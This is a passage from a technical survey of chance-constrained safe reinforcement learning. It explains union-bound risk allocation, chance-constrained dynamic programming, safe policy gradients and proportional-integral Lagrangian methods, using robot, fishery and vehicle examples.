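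One alternative is to limit the remaining risk in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) requires a minimum probability of staying safe over a window of future steps from each state, and estimates that probability with a neural network. Shen and colleagues also use this type of constraint. Such a limit forces the robot in the corner to take the slow way. It also rules out deliberate failure, since a robot about to drive into the stairwell has a remaining risk of 100%.

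If the window is shorter than the episode, the total risk can exceed the limit. For example, with a limit of 1% over the next 10 steps, a 100-step episode can fail with a probability of up to $1-0.99^{10}\approx9.6\%$. A window that always extends to the end of the episode avoids this, because the limit at the first step then covers the whole episode.

A limit in every state can also be impossible to meet. If even the safest way out of the corner failed 5% of the time, no policy could satisfy a 1% limit there, and the robot cannot always avoid slipping into the corner. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) uses dynamic programming to compute the minimum remaining risk for each state, which is the lowest feasible limit there. For a failure probability, this minimum is $1-V_t(s)$ from the safety check above.

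*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead makes the remaining risk allowance part of the state. At each step, the policy chooses an action and divides the current allowance among the possible next states. For the robot, a 1% allowance could become 60% in the corner and about 0.4% everywhere else, since $0.01\times0.6+0.99\times0.004\approx0.01$. Later decisions are then consistent with the original plan, but the robot still takes the 60% risk. To prevent that, the designer must also cap the allowance in each state.

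*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes a planner that updates its risk bound after every step. When it detects that it can no longer guarantee the original bound, it chooses actions that minimize the risk. In the corner with a 5% minimum, a robot using this planner would take the safest way out, even though it couldn't bring the risk down to 1%.

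## Splitting the failure limit across time steps with the union bound

The exact method needs a known model with few enough states to list. An approach that needs less computation gives each time step its own small failure limit, chosen so that the limits add up to $\delta$. A policy that meets every step's limit also meets the limit for the episode, so a planner can check one step at a time. But this approach counts a failure once for every step it lasts, so it often produces a policy that is much safer than the designer asked for and earns less reward.

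### From one probability to a sum

Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. The episode fails if $N$ is at least 1, so the failure indicator (1 for a failed episode, 0 otherwise) never exceeds $N$. Taking averages gives the union bound, or Boole's inequality:

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{P}_\pi(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[N]=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U).$$

The argument does not assume that the steps are independent. It holds for any policy and any dynamics.

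A designer can therefore choose limits $\delta_0,\dots,\delta_T$ that add up to at most $\delta$ and require $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U)\le\delta_t$ at every step. This turns the joint constraint into stage-wise constraints. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, call the choice of these limits risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the mathematical step to Prékopa and compares the problem to finding the best way to divide a scarce resource whose total is fixed.

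It is also possible to limit the sum itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\}\Big]\le\delta .$$

Limiting the sum of the per-step failure probabilities is the same as setting an expected-cost budget in which every unsafe step has a cost of 1. A policy meets this budget exactly when it meets some allocation of the failure limit across steps, because its own step probabilities can serve as the allocation. The budget is therefore never stricter than a fixed allocation. Standard algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes can handle this constraint without modification. Wachi and colleagues list many of them, including constrained policy optimization (CPO) and several methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training.

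Chen and colleagues write the same budget as a minimum average fraction of safe steps, $1-\delta/(T+1)$. With a 1% failure limit and 100-step episodes, the robot has to be safe on 99.99% of steps on average. A designer who set this fraction to 99% to match the 1% limit would allow an average of one unsafe step per episode, so the robot could fail in every episode.

### How far the sum overstates the risk

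The gap between the two sides of the bound has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]=p(\pi)\times\mathbb{E}_\pi[N\mid N\ge1].$$

The sum overstates the failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode.

Suppose the robot has an independent 0.0001 chance of being unsafe at each of 100 steps. The union bound gives a failure probability of at most 0.01, and the true value is $1-0.9999^{100}\approx0.00995$. The two are close because an episode rarely contains more than one unsafe step. Now suppose each failure lasts 20 steps because the robot takes that long to return to safety. The sum of the per-step probabilities is the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting it to 0.01 allows failures in only 0.0005 of episodes, or 1 in 2,000, when the designer was willing to accept 1 in 100.

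The factor also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If the robot chooses an action 10 times per second, a two-second failure lasts 20 steps. At 100 actions per second it lasts 200 steps, and the same budget allows only 1 failure in 20,000 episodes, even if the robot's physical behaviour is unchanged. Permanent failures are the worst case because every remaining step in the episode counts as unsafe. Schmid and colleagues note that the approximation is known to be conservative over long time horizons.

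Using the failure flag to count only the first unsafe step in each episode removes the gap. Let $B_t$ be the event that the first unsafe step is step $t$. The probabilities of these events sum to exactly $p(\pi)$, even if the policy cannot observe the flag, though such a policy may earn less reward than one that can.

An intermediate choice is to count 1 for a start on an unsafe tile and 1 for every move from a safe tile to an unsafe one, so 20 consecutive unsafe steps count as 1 instead of 20. The count at each step depends only on the current and previous states. The expected total lies between $p$ and $\mathbb{E}[N]$, and it equals $p$ if the robot never enters the unsafe set twice in an episode.

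An algorithm that learns from simulated episodes therefore has little reason to count every unsafe step, because it can record first entries just as easily. Planners that calculate probabilities from formulas do have a reason, because the probability of being unsafe at step $t$ depends only on the distribution of the state at that step, whereas the probability of $B_t$ depends on the joint distribution of all states up to $t$. For Gaussian disturbances, the probability of being unsafe at one step is often a one-dimensional calculation, while the probability of $B_t$ is an integral over many dimensions. This is why the union bound became popular in control engineering.

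### Safety margins and the equal split

Suppose Gaussian gusts push the robot sideways, so that its position at step $t$ varies around the planned position with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. To keep the probability of crossing a straight edge below $\delta_t$, the planned path must stay at least

$$m_t=\sigma_t\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t)$$

away from that edge, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The random problem becomes an ordinary path-planning problem with the edge moved inward by $m_t$.

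The simplest allocation gives every step an equal share of the failure limit. For a limit of 1% over 100 steps, each step gets 0.01%, which requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations. If only one step had any risk, it could use the full 1%, with a margin of 2.33 standard deviations. Dividing the limit by 100 makes the margin only about 60% wider because the Gaussian distribution has thin tails. With heavier tails, the increase would be larger.

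The equal split is wasteful when most of the path is far from danger. Suppose the robot passes close to the stairwell on only five steps. If each of the other 95 steps is allowed a failure probability of one in a million, each of the five can have almost 0.2%. Their margin then falls from 3.72 to 2.88 standard deviations, which allows a shorter path near the stairwell.

Ono and Williams use the example of a racing driver to show why the limit might be split unevenly. The driver must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Cutting a corner saves a lot of time but driving close to the wall on a straight saves none, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and a narrow one at the corners.

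### Finding a better allocation

To find such an allocation, Ono and Williams alternate between two calculations. One plans the best path for the current step limits, and the other changes the limits. The procedure starts from the equal split and repeats these steps:

1. Plan the best path for the current margins.
2. Find the steps where the path touches its margin. The limits at these steps are active, which means that they restrict the path.
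3. At every other step, reduce $\delta_t$ part of the way towards the actual probability of being unsafe there.
4. Divide the risk saved in this way equally among the active steps.

Suppose there are four steps and a total limit of 1%, so each step starts with a limit of 0.25%. The path touches its margin only at the corner, and the actual risk at each of the other three steps is 0.01%. If the algorithm moves the limits at those three steps 70% of the way towards the actual risk, each falls to 0.082%. This frees about 0.5%, which the algorithm adds to the corner's limit, raising it to 0.75%. The corner's margin shrinks from 2.81 to 2.43 standard deviations, and the planner looks for a new path.

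The objective cannot get worse from one round to the next. Tightening an inactive limit leaves the current path available as long as the limit stays above the actual risk, and loosening an active limit only adds more paths. The procedure can still stop before it finds the best allocation, because it halts when every limit is active. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), prove that choosing the allocation is a convex problem for linear systems with Gaussian disturbances if the planning objective is convex and the failure limit is at most 50%. Slower standard methods can then find the best allocation, which can be used to check the faster procedure's result.

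In their first test, an underwater vehicle mapping the sea floor had to fly as low as possible for 20 steps while keeping the probability of hitting the bottom below 5%. They compared risk allocation with ellipsoidal relaxation, an earlier and more cautious way of decomposing the joint constraint, and with particle control, which plans directly against a set of simulated disturbances (20 in this test). They measured the actual failure probability of each plan in 100,000 simulations.

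| Method | Average planned altitude (m) | Actual failure probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

Particle control gave the lowest altitude but exceeded the failure limit, since 20 samples give little information about a 5% probability. Ono and Williams reason that the best valid altitude lies between 51.1 and 55.2, which would put the loss from risk allocation below 10%. The large gain over ellipsoidal relaxation does not isolate the value of a good allocation, because ellipsoidal relaxation also uses a looser bound than an equal split under the union bound.

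In 237 randomly generated control problems with the same limit, risk allocation had an average failure probability of 3.78%. Its average control effort was 0.091, compared with 0.350 for ellipsoidal relaxation. The standard methods for convex problems, stopped after 300 rounds, did slightly worse than risk allocation on average and took at least about 80 times as long.

In both tests the plans used about three quarters of the allowed failure probability. The unused quarter is mostly overlap, since a vehicle that is too low at one step is often still too low at the next. No allocation can recover this overlap. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), which applies the union bound to the operation of power networks, also describes the bound as conservative under both equal and optimal allocation because it ignores the probability that several violations happen together.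 The paper proposes estimating that probability, solving the problem again with the estimate, and repeating until the estimate and the solution agree.

Ono and Williams plan a fixed sequence of actions, so the planner cannot change how far disturbances spread the robot's position. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) also let the planner choose how strongly the controller corrects deviations from the path. The margin $\sigma_t\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t)$ then depends on both the controller, which affects $\sigma_t$, and the allocation, which sets $\delta_t$. Because optimizing both at once is difficult, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras fix the allocation, compute the best controller with a convex program, update the allocation, and repeat. They apply this method to a spacecraft that must stay within a line-of-sight region while approaching another spacecraft.

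### Replanning during the episode

At each step, a model predictive controller makes such a plan for several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. The union bound suits this scheme because each plan must be ready before the next action. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) runs iterative risk allocation inside the controller. With the allocation fixed, the controller solves a quadratic program, which is fast, and repeats this with new allocations until the objective stops improving. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same decomposition.

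*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control* by Pfrommer and colleagues (2022) combines model predictive control with reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues list it among the few methods for joint chance constraints and credit it with safety guarantees both during and after training. It assumes known, linear dynamics that do not change over time. A robot with slipping wheels on an unknown floor would violate this assumption.

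Replanning can raise an episode's failure probability above the limit set for each plan. Suppose the controller plans 20 steps ahead with a limit of 1% on each plan. With an equal split, every action it carries out has a risk of up to 0.05%, so an episode of 100 steps can fail with a probability of up to about 5%. With an optimized split, the total can be even higher because each new plan may assign most of its 1% to the next step.

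The controller can keep the original limit by subtracting the share of each completed step from the allowance for the rest of the episode. The shares then never add up to more than $\delta$, whatever disturbances occur. But a strong gust may leave the robot in a position where no plan fits the remaining allowance, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case.

Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that convex methods of this kind are faster than exact dynamic programming. But these methods need convex safe sets and particular types of dynamics and noise. The floor around a stairwell is not convex, since a straight line between two safe points can cross the opening. A planner must therefore choose which side to pass on, for example with a mixed-integer program, which takes longer to solve.

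### One price for every unsafe step

Ono, Pavone and colleagues brought the union bound to dynamic programming in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (2015). Earlier constrained versions of dynamic programming could handle only constraints that, like the reward, are sums over steps. The failure probability is not such a sum, but the union bound's upper limit on it, the expected number of unsafe steps, is. As the engineering magazine Tech Briefs explains, a Lagrange multiplier moves this sum into the objective, and a standard dynamic program solves the result.

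In the notation used so far, the algorithm maximizes $J(\pi)-\lambda(\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]-\delta)$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the backward calculation is

$$Q_t(s)=-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{s\in U\}+\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q_{t+1}(s')\Big],$$

with $Q_{T+1}=0$. Each tile needs only one value per step, because the penalty for standing on an unsafe tile is the same whether or not the robot has failed before. A bisection search then finds the value of $\lambda$ at which the expected number of unsafe steps meets the budget.

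The designer does not have to choose an allocation, because the same multiplier $\lambda$ applies at every step. The robot takes a risk wherever the reward gained exceeds $\lambda$ times the added number of unsafe steps, so moving risk from one step to another would not increase the reward. The allocation also adapts to disturbances, since the policy chooses its action after observing the current tile.

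The exact method differs from this recursion only in that it applies the penalty $\lambda$ once per failed episode instead of once per unsafe step. Schmid and colleagues found that their exact algorithm also tended to be slightly faster, because it reuses the values for robots that have already failed. The union bound therefore saves no computation time where dynamic programming is practical.

### How much reward the bound costs

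Schmid and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the fishery described earlier and on a simulated vehicle in a square area of 50 by 50 units. The vehicle moved at constant speed for 20 steps. The policy controlled only its direction, while random disturbances pushed it off course. The goal was to minimize the squared distance from the centre, summed over all steps. In the second of two layouts, the unsafe area covered the centre, so the positions with the smallest squared distance were forbidden.

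The union bound can reduce performance in two ways. The penalty for each unsafe step changes the policy, and the bound then overstates how often this policy fails. To separate these effects, Schmid and colleagues sometimes kept the per-step penalty but adjusted $\lambda$ until the true probability of safety reached the target. The table shows these results next to those of the full union bound.

| Task | Required safety | Exact method | Penalty per step, true probability | Penalty per step, union bound |
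|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first layout (cost) | 90% | 7,260 | 7,580 | not reported |
| Vehicle, second layout (cost) | 60% | 4,122 | not reported | 5,822 |
| Vehicle, second layout (cost) | 10% | 1,522 | 3,330 | 4,113 |
| Fishery (catch, higher is better) | 75% | 130.13 | 121.69 | no feasible policy |

At 90% safety, the penalty per step raised the cost by roughly 4%, based on 150 simulated runs of each policy. The full union bound raised the cost by 41% at 60% safety and made it 2.7 times as high at 10%. About 70% of the increase at 10% came from the changed policy and the rest from the overstated failure probability. Measuring the true probability by simulation and relaxing the budget accordingly would therefore have recovered only about 30% of that increase.

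The vehicle's behaviour explains the difference. Under a penalty per step, it left the unsafe area as quickly as it could after entering, even if that meant a detour, whereas under a single penalty it drove on through. Some designers would prefer the first behaviour, which for them partly justifies the higher cost. But they then care about time spent in the unsafe area as well as the probability of failure, and a separate limit on that time would be clearer.

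In the fishery, no policy could meet the union bound, although the exact method found a policy with the required 75% probability of staying safe. A collapsed fish stock almost never recovers, so an early collapse adds up to 100 unsafe steps, while the bound allows an average of only 0.25 per episode. To get a policy for comparison, Schmid and colleagues adjusted the penalty per unsafe step based on the true probability of staying safe instead of the bound. The resulting policy fished cautiously for most of the period, then crashed the stock near the end, when only a few steps were left to be penalized. Its catch was 6% smaller than the exact policy's.

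A penalty per step can also lead an algorithm to pick the less safe of two policies. Schmid and colleagues give an example with two policies that cost the same:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When it fails | At the start | At the last step |
| Unsafe steps per failure | 3 | 1 |
| Failure probability | 10% | 20% |
| Average unsafe steps | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The expected penalty is $0.3\lambda$ for policy 1 and $0.2\lambda$ for policy 2, so the algorithm chooses policy 2 for every positive $\lambda$. With a failure limit of 15%, policy 1 is acceptable, but a union-bound budget of 0.15 rejects both policies. An algorithm that enforces the budget never accepts a policy that exceeds the failure limit, but it can report that a problem has no solution when one exists.

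These experiments allow failure in 10% to 90% of episodes, far more than a limit such as 1 in 1,000 would. Schmid and colleagues observe that the difference disappears as safety approaches 100%, if complete safety is achievable. The difference $\mathbb{E}[N]-p$ does shrink along with $p$, but the ratio $\mathbb{E}[N]/p$ need not. If failures last 20 steps, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still becomes an effective limit of 1 in 20,000. How much this matters depends on how much more reward the robot could earn if it were allowed the full 1 in 1,000.

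### A guarantee on the lost reward

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. Let $J^*$ be the highest reward under the joint constraint and $\hat J$ the highest reward under the union-bound budget, written as a limit of $\delta/(T+1)$ on the average fraction of unsafe steps. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the best Lagrange multiplier for that budget. Then

$$\hat J\ \le\ J^*\ \le\ \hat J+\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

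The first inequality holds because every policy within the budget also meets the joint constraint. For the second, a policy that fails with probability at most $\delta$ has an average fraction of unsafe steps of at most $\delta$, even if every step of a failed episode is unsafe. Raising the budget from $\delta/(T+1)$ to $\delta$ therefore admits every policy that meets the joint constraint. This raises the budget by $\delta T/(T+1)$, and $\hat\lambda$ is the marginal gain in reward per unit of budget at $\delta/(T+1)$. Since each further increase in the budget adds no more reward than the one before, the total gain is at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta T/(T+1)$.

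That last step relies on the theorem's main assumption, that the parameters can represent every possible policy. No finite neural network satisfies this exactly. Chen and colleagues state that the result still holds for networks that can approximate any policy closely, with an additional error that shrinks as the network grows. The result does not cover a training run that ends at a poor solution, because $\hat J$ and $J^*$ are the best achievable rewards.

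The three routes across the room show how informative the guarantee is. They earn 100, 94 and 80 points and fail in 4%, 1% and 0% of crossings. Suppose a crossing takes 100 steps and each failure lasts 20 steps. Switching from the wall route to the middle route gains 14 points and raises the unsafe fraction by $0.01\times20/100=0.002$, a gain of $14/0.002=7{,}000$ points per unit of unsafe fraction.

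| Failure limit | Best reward, exact | Best reward, union bound | Actual loss | Largest loss the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.0 | 81.4 | 14.6 | 138.6 |
| 0.1% | 81.4 | 80.07 | 1.33 | 6.93 |

At a limit of 2%, the guarantee is useless because no route earns more than 100 points. At 0.1%, it caps the loss at 7 points. The actual loss is 1.33 points, but that is nearly all the robot could have gained over the wall route. Under the exact method, the robot takes the middle route in 10% of crossings, while the union bound allows it in only 0.5%.

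Chen and colleagues caution that $\hat\lambda$ depends on $\delta$, so the loss may not vanish as $\delta$ approaches 0, even though the formula seems to imply that it does. In the example, $\hat\lambda$ stays at 7,000 because the wall route is completely safe. In a task where avoiding the last few failures sacrifices more and more performance, $\hat\lambda$ can rise as $\delta$ falls, so the product may shrink slowly. If no policy meets the budget, as in the fishery, the theorem gives no useful limit on the loss.

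### Why the count must not be discounted

The budget guarantees the limit on failure probability only if every unsafe step counts in full. Wachi and colleagues prove that the budget is a conservative approximation when the discount factor for safety is 1. Learning algorithms commonly use 0.99 instead, so a failure at step 200 counts as only $0.99^{200}=0.13$. With a discounted budget of 0.01, the robot could be in the edge row at step 200 alone in up to 7.5% of episodes and remain within budget.

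Long failures cause the opposite error. A failure that begins at step 200 and lasts 20 steps has a discounted count of about 2.4, so the budget is stricter than the designer intended. A discounted budget can overstate or understate the failure probability, depending on when failures happen and how long they last, which the designer usually doesn't know before training.

A discounted count does bound the probability of failure, but for episodes of random length. Suppose that after each step the episode continues with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends. The chance of reaching step $t$ is $0.99^t$, so the discounted count equals the expected number of unsafe steps before the episode ends. By the union bound, the probability of any failure in the episode is at most this number. These episodes last 100 steps on average. The bound may suit a task whose length is random, but for a task that always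 lasts 1,000 steps, it barely limits failures in the second half.

A designer who has to use discounting can restore the guarantee by tightening the budget. Every unsafe step up to $T$ counts for at least $\gamma^T$, so a failed episode has a discounted count of at least $\gamma^T$, and

$$p(\pi)\le\gamma^{-T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\}\Big].$$

Setting the discounted budget to $\delta\gamma^T$ therefore guarantees $p\le\delta$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this divides the budget by about 7.5 when $T=200$, but by about 23,000 when $T=1{,}000$, which leaves the robot almost no allowance for early failures. It is usually better to discount the reward but not the safety cost.

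## Following the gradient of the failure probability

The union bound lets standard learning algorithms enforce a joint constraint, but often at a much stricter level than the designer intended. An algorithm can avoid this by using simulated episodes to estimate how the failure probability itself changes with each policy parameter. Unlike exact dynamic programming, this approach works for neural networks and does not need a list of states.

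### The score-function gradient

Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $F(h)$ for the failure indicator, which is 1 if trajectory $h$ contains a failure and 0 otherwise. With $\mu(s_0)$ for the probability of the starting state, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P_\theta(h)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The failure probability is the sum of $F(h)P_\theta(h)$ over all trajectories. To differentiate it, we use the identity $\nabla P_\theta=P_\theta\nabla\log P_\theta$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting and transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. This leaves

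$$\nabla_\theta\, p=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[F(h)\,S(h)\big],\qquad S(h)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The sum $S(h)$, called the score function, points in the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. To estimate the gradient, an algorithm runs a batch of episodes, adds up the scores of the failed episodes and divides by the size of the batch. It does not need the transition probabilities, but the policy must choose actions at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with $\theta$.

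The formula works even though the indicator $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the unsafe set, because it differentiates only the trajectory probabilities. Changing $\theta$ changes how likely a given trajectory is, but not whether it contains a failure.

### A policy with one parameter

The robot from the earlier example has one move left. A short move earns 10 points and slips into the edge row 2% of the time, and a long move earns 4 points and never slips. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and chooses the short move with probability $x=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$.

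The score is $1-x$ after a short move and $-x$ after a long one. At $\theta=0$ the robot picks each move half the time, so the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. An episode fails only if the robot makes a short move and slips, which happens in 1% of episodes, so the gradient is $0.01\times0.5=0.005$. Differentiating $p=0.02x$ directly with respect to $\theta$ gives $0.02\,x(1-x)$, which is also 0.005 at $x=0.5$.

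The expected reward is $4+6x$, with derivative $6x(1-x)$. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the gradient of $J-\lambda p$ is therefore

$$(6-0.02\lambda)\,x(1-x).$$

Below $\lambda=300$ the gradient pushes the policy towards the short move, and above 300 towards the long one. At exactly 300 it is zero for every $x$.

### Safe policy gradients

Chen and colleagues derived this kind of gradient for the probability of staying safe and named the estimators safe policy gradients (SPG). Their first version, SPG-REINFORCE, is named after REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that weights scores by reward. It runs one episode and uses the score if every step was safe, or zero otherwise. In the ordinary reward gradient, the weight on an action includes only the rewards that follow it, but here it depends on the whole episode, because a failure at step 3 makes the episode a failure whatever the robot does later.

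An episode that fails at its last step therefore teaches SPG-REINFORCE nothing, even if the earlier actions were good. The second version, SPG-Actor-Critic, gives each step its own weight:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\{s_0,\dots,s_t\notin U\}\;q(s_t,a_t)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $q(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of staying safe from step $t+1$ to the end. The policy is the actor, and a separate learned function, the critic, estimates $q$. Every step before the first failure now contributes to the gradient.

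The critic reduces noise because it replaces the outcome of one episode with the average outcome after the same state and action. If the critic is exact, this cannot increase the variance for a single step, by the law of total variance. But the full estimate is a sum over steps, and correlations between steps could offset the gain. Chen and colleagues prove the reduction only for the sum of the weights without the scores, and they describe the claim about the full gradient as an intuition.

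The one-move robot shows how much the choice of weight matters. These are the standard deviations of a one-episode estimate at $\theta=0$, where the true gradient has size 0.005:

| Weight on the score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 if the episode is safe | 0.497 |
| Exact probability of staying safe | 0.495 |
| 1 if the episode fails | 0.050 |
| Exact probability of failing | 0.005 |

Subtracting a constant from the weight leaves the average unchanged, because the score averages to zero. Weighting by failure instead of safety is the same as subtracting 1 and reversing the sign, and here it cuts the standard deviation by a factor of ten. The critic helps little on its own, since with one move most of the noise comes from the choice of move. Implementations of the safe policy gradients should therefore subtract a constant near the average probability of staying safe. The exact critic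 in the table also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a real critic has to learn the difference between 2% and 0% from failures, which become rarer as $p$ shrinks.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier in turn

Chen and colleagues put the gradient into a primal-dual algorithm, which alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable):

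1. Run an episode and estimate the gradient of $J-\lambda p$.
2. Move $\theta$ a small step along it.
3. Run the updated policy. If the episode is safe, lower $\lambda$ by $\eta\delta$. If it fails, raise $\lambda$ by $\eta(1-\delta)$. Never let $\lambda$ fall below zero.

With a failure limit of 5% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.002, each safe episode lowers $\lambda$ by 0.0001 and each failure raises it by 0.0019. The changes cancel when one episode in 20 fails.

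The first experiment tested the algorithm on a point that had to reach a goal among five obstacles in 20 steps, with a failure limit of 5%. Each version was trained five times for 250,000 episodes. The running average of the probability of safety approached 95% with both gradients, but SPG-Actor-Critic approached it faster and with less variation between runs. Its critic, which was simple and well suited to the task, was a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters.

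In the next task, a simulated moon lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout a landing, again with a 5% limit. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 200 landings.

| Method | Landings without a violation |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cumulative-cost constraint | 89.0% |
| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

SPG-REINFORCE missed the target slightly, with a return similar to that of the cumulative-cost method. SPG-Actor-Critic met the target with a return close to the unconstrained one. Any policy within the union-bound budget for a 5% limit is safe at least 95% of the time, so the cumulative-cost method, at 89.0%, must have used a looser budget or exceeded its budget. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the formulation.

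Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robots that drive to goals around hazards. The experiments there used ten trained policies per method, each evaluated five times. The baselines used DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions.

| Method | Point robot: return | Point robot: safety | Car robot: return | Car robot: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59% | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88% |
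| Cumulative-cost constraint | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39% | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30% | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06% |

SPG-Actor-Critic had a clearly higher return for the car. For the point robot, the difference of about 1 is small compared with the spread of about 6. The stated limit in the first two tasks was 5%, far above a limit such as 1 in 1,000.

### What "feasible on average" guarantees

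Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm is feasible on average: over a long training run, the average failure probability of all the policies it produces is at most $\delta$. The argument follows from the update of $\lambda$. If training starts at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier after $k$ updates, then

$$\text{fraction of failed episodes}-\delta\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_k}{\eta k}.$$

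If $\lambda$ stays bounded, the excess on the right shrinks to zero as training continues, but this can happen slowly. With the navigation task's settings, a final multiplier of 20 gives $20/(0.002\times250{,}000)=0.04$, so the bound still permits failures in 9% of training episodes.

The guarantee holds on average over the sequence of policies, not for the final policy. A sequence that alternates between failure probabilities of 0% and 10% meets a 5% limit on average, but a designer who keeps only the final policy may get either. One remedy is to store the policies and choose one at random before each episode, as with the mixtures in the exact method. In the navigation task, the plotted values are averages over training, so they do not show how much the policy fluctuated.

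To show that $\lambda$ stays bounded, the proof assumes that some policy is strictly safer than the limit and that step 2 runs until $J-\lambda p$ is within a small error of its global maximum. Chen and colleagues call this the ideal version of the algorithm. The theorem does not apply to the practical version used in their experiments, which takes a single gradient step.

### Keeping the multiplier under control

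The one-move robot shows why a policy can keep fluctuating. Suppose the failure limit is 0.5%, so the robot should choose the short move a quarter of the time. While $\lambda$ is below 300, the robot chooses the short move more and more often, and failures push $\lambda$ up. When $\lambda$ passes 300, the robot is failing too often, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. The robot then chooses the short move too rarely, and $\lambda$ falls below 300 again. With very small steps, the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average failure probability over a cycle is exactly 0.5%, but the policy satisfies the limit only part of the time.

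A penalty method avoids this delay by setting the multiplier in proportion to the current violation, $\lambda=K_P\max(p-\delta,0)$, with a fixed weight $K_P$. But it needs a violation to produce any pressure. The robot comes to rest where $\lambda=300$, so its failure probability ends up $300/K_P$ above the limit:

| Penalty weight | Final failure probability (limit 0.5%) |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.5% |
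| 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53% |

A large weight brings the policy close to the limit, but it also makes training unstable, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimate of $p$ can then change $\lambda$ by 1,000.

Control engineers face the same choice when they design a thermostat. A proportional controller reacts to the current error and settles off target, and an integral controller reacts to the accumulated error and tends to overshoot. Peng, Mu and colleagues, in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identify the penalty method with the first and the ordinary Lagrangian update with the second. Their method adds the two:

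$$\Delta=\hat p-\delta,\qquad I\leftarrow\max(I+K_S\Delta,\,0),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max(K_P\Delta+K_I I,\,0),$$

where $\hat p$ is the fraction of simulated trajectories that fail. The robot can now rest exactly at the limit, with $\Delta=0$ and the integral part supplying the whole 300. The proportional part damps the cycle by reacting before the integral has caught up.

The factor $K_S$ deals with a problem specific to strict limits. If the limit is 0.1% and the untrained policy fails half the time, each iteration adds about 0.5 to $I$. Once the policy stops failing, $\Delta$ is −0.001, so undoing a single early iteration takes about 500 later ones, and the policy remains much too cautious in the meantime. Peng and colleagues use a remedy they call integral separation, setting $K_S$ to 0 when the failure probability exceeds the limit by more than 20 percentage points, to 0.3 between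 5 and 20 points, and to 1 below that.

They tested the method on a simulated car that earned reward for driving fast and close behind another car, whose speed varied at random. The gap had to stay above 2 metres for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. Each training iteration used 4,096 simulated trajectories, and they repeated each run five times with required safety of 90% and 99.9%.

- The penalty method failed to reach the required safety with a weight of 12, and with a weight of 80 it oscillated and still did not fully meet it.
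- The ordinary Lagrangian method diverged with an integral coefficient of 0.6. With 18 it basically met the constraint, but it oscillated at the 90% level.
- The combined method, with $K_P=15$ and $K_I=0.6$, met both levels without periodic oscillation and earned the most reward of the methods that were safe enough.

In separate runs that started from unsafe policies, removing integral separation at 99.9% made the policy completely safe quickly, as predicted, but it then earned little reward for a long time.

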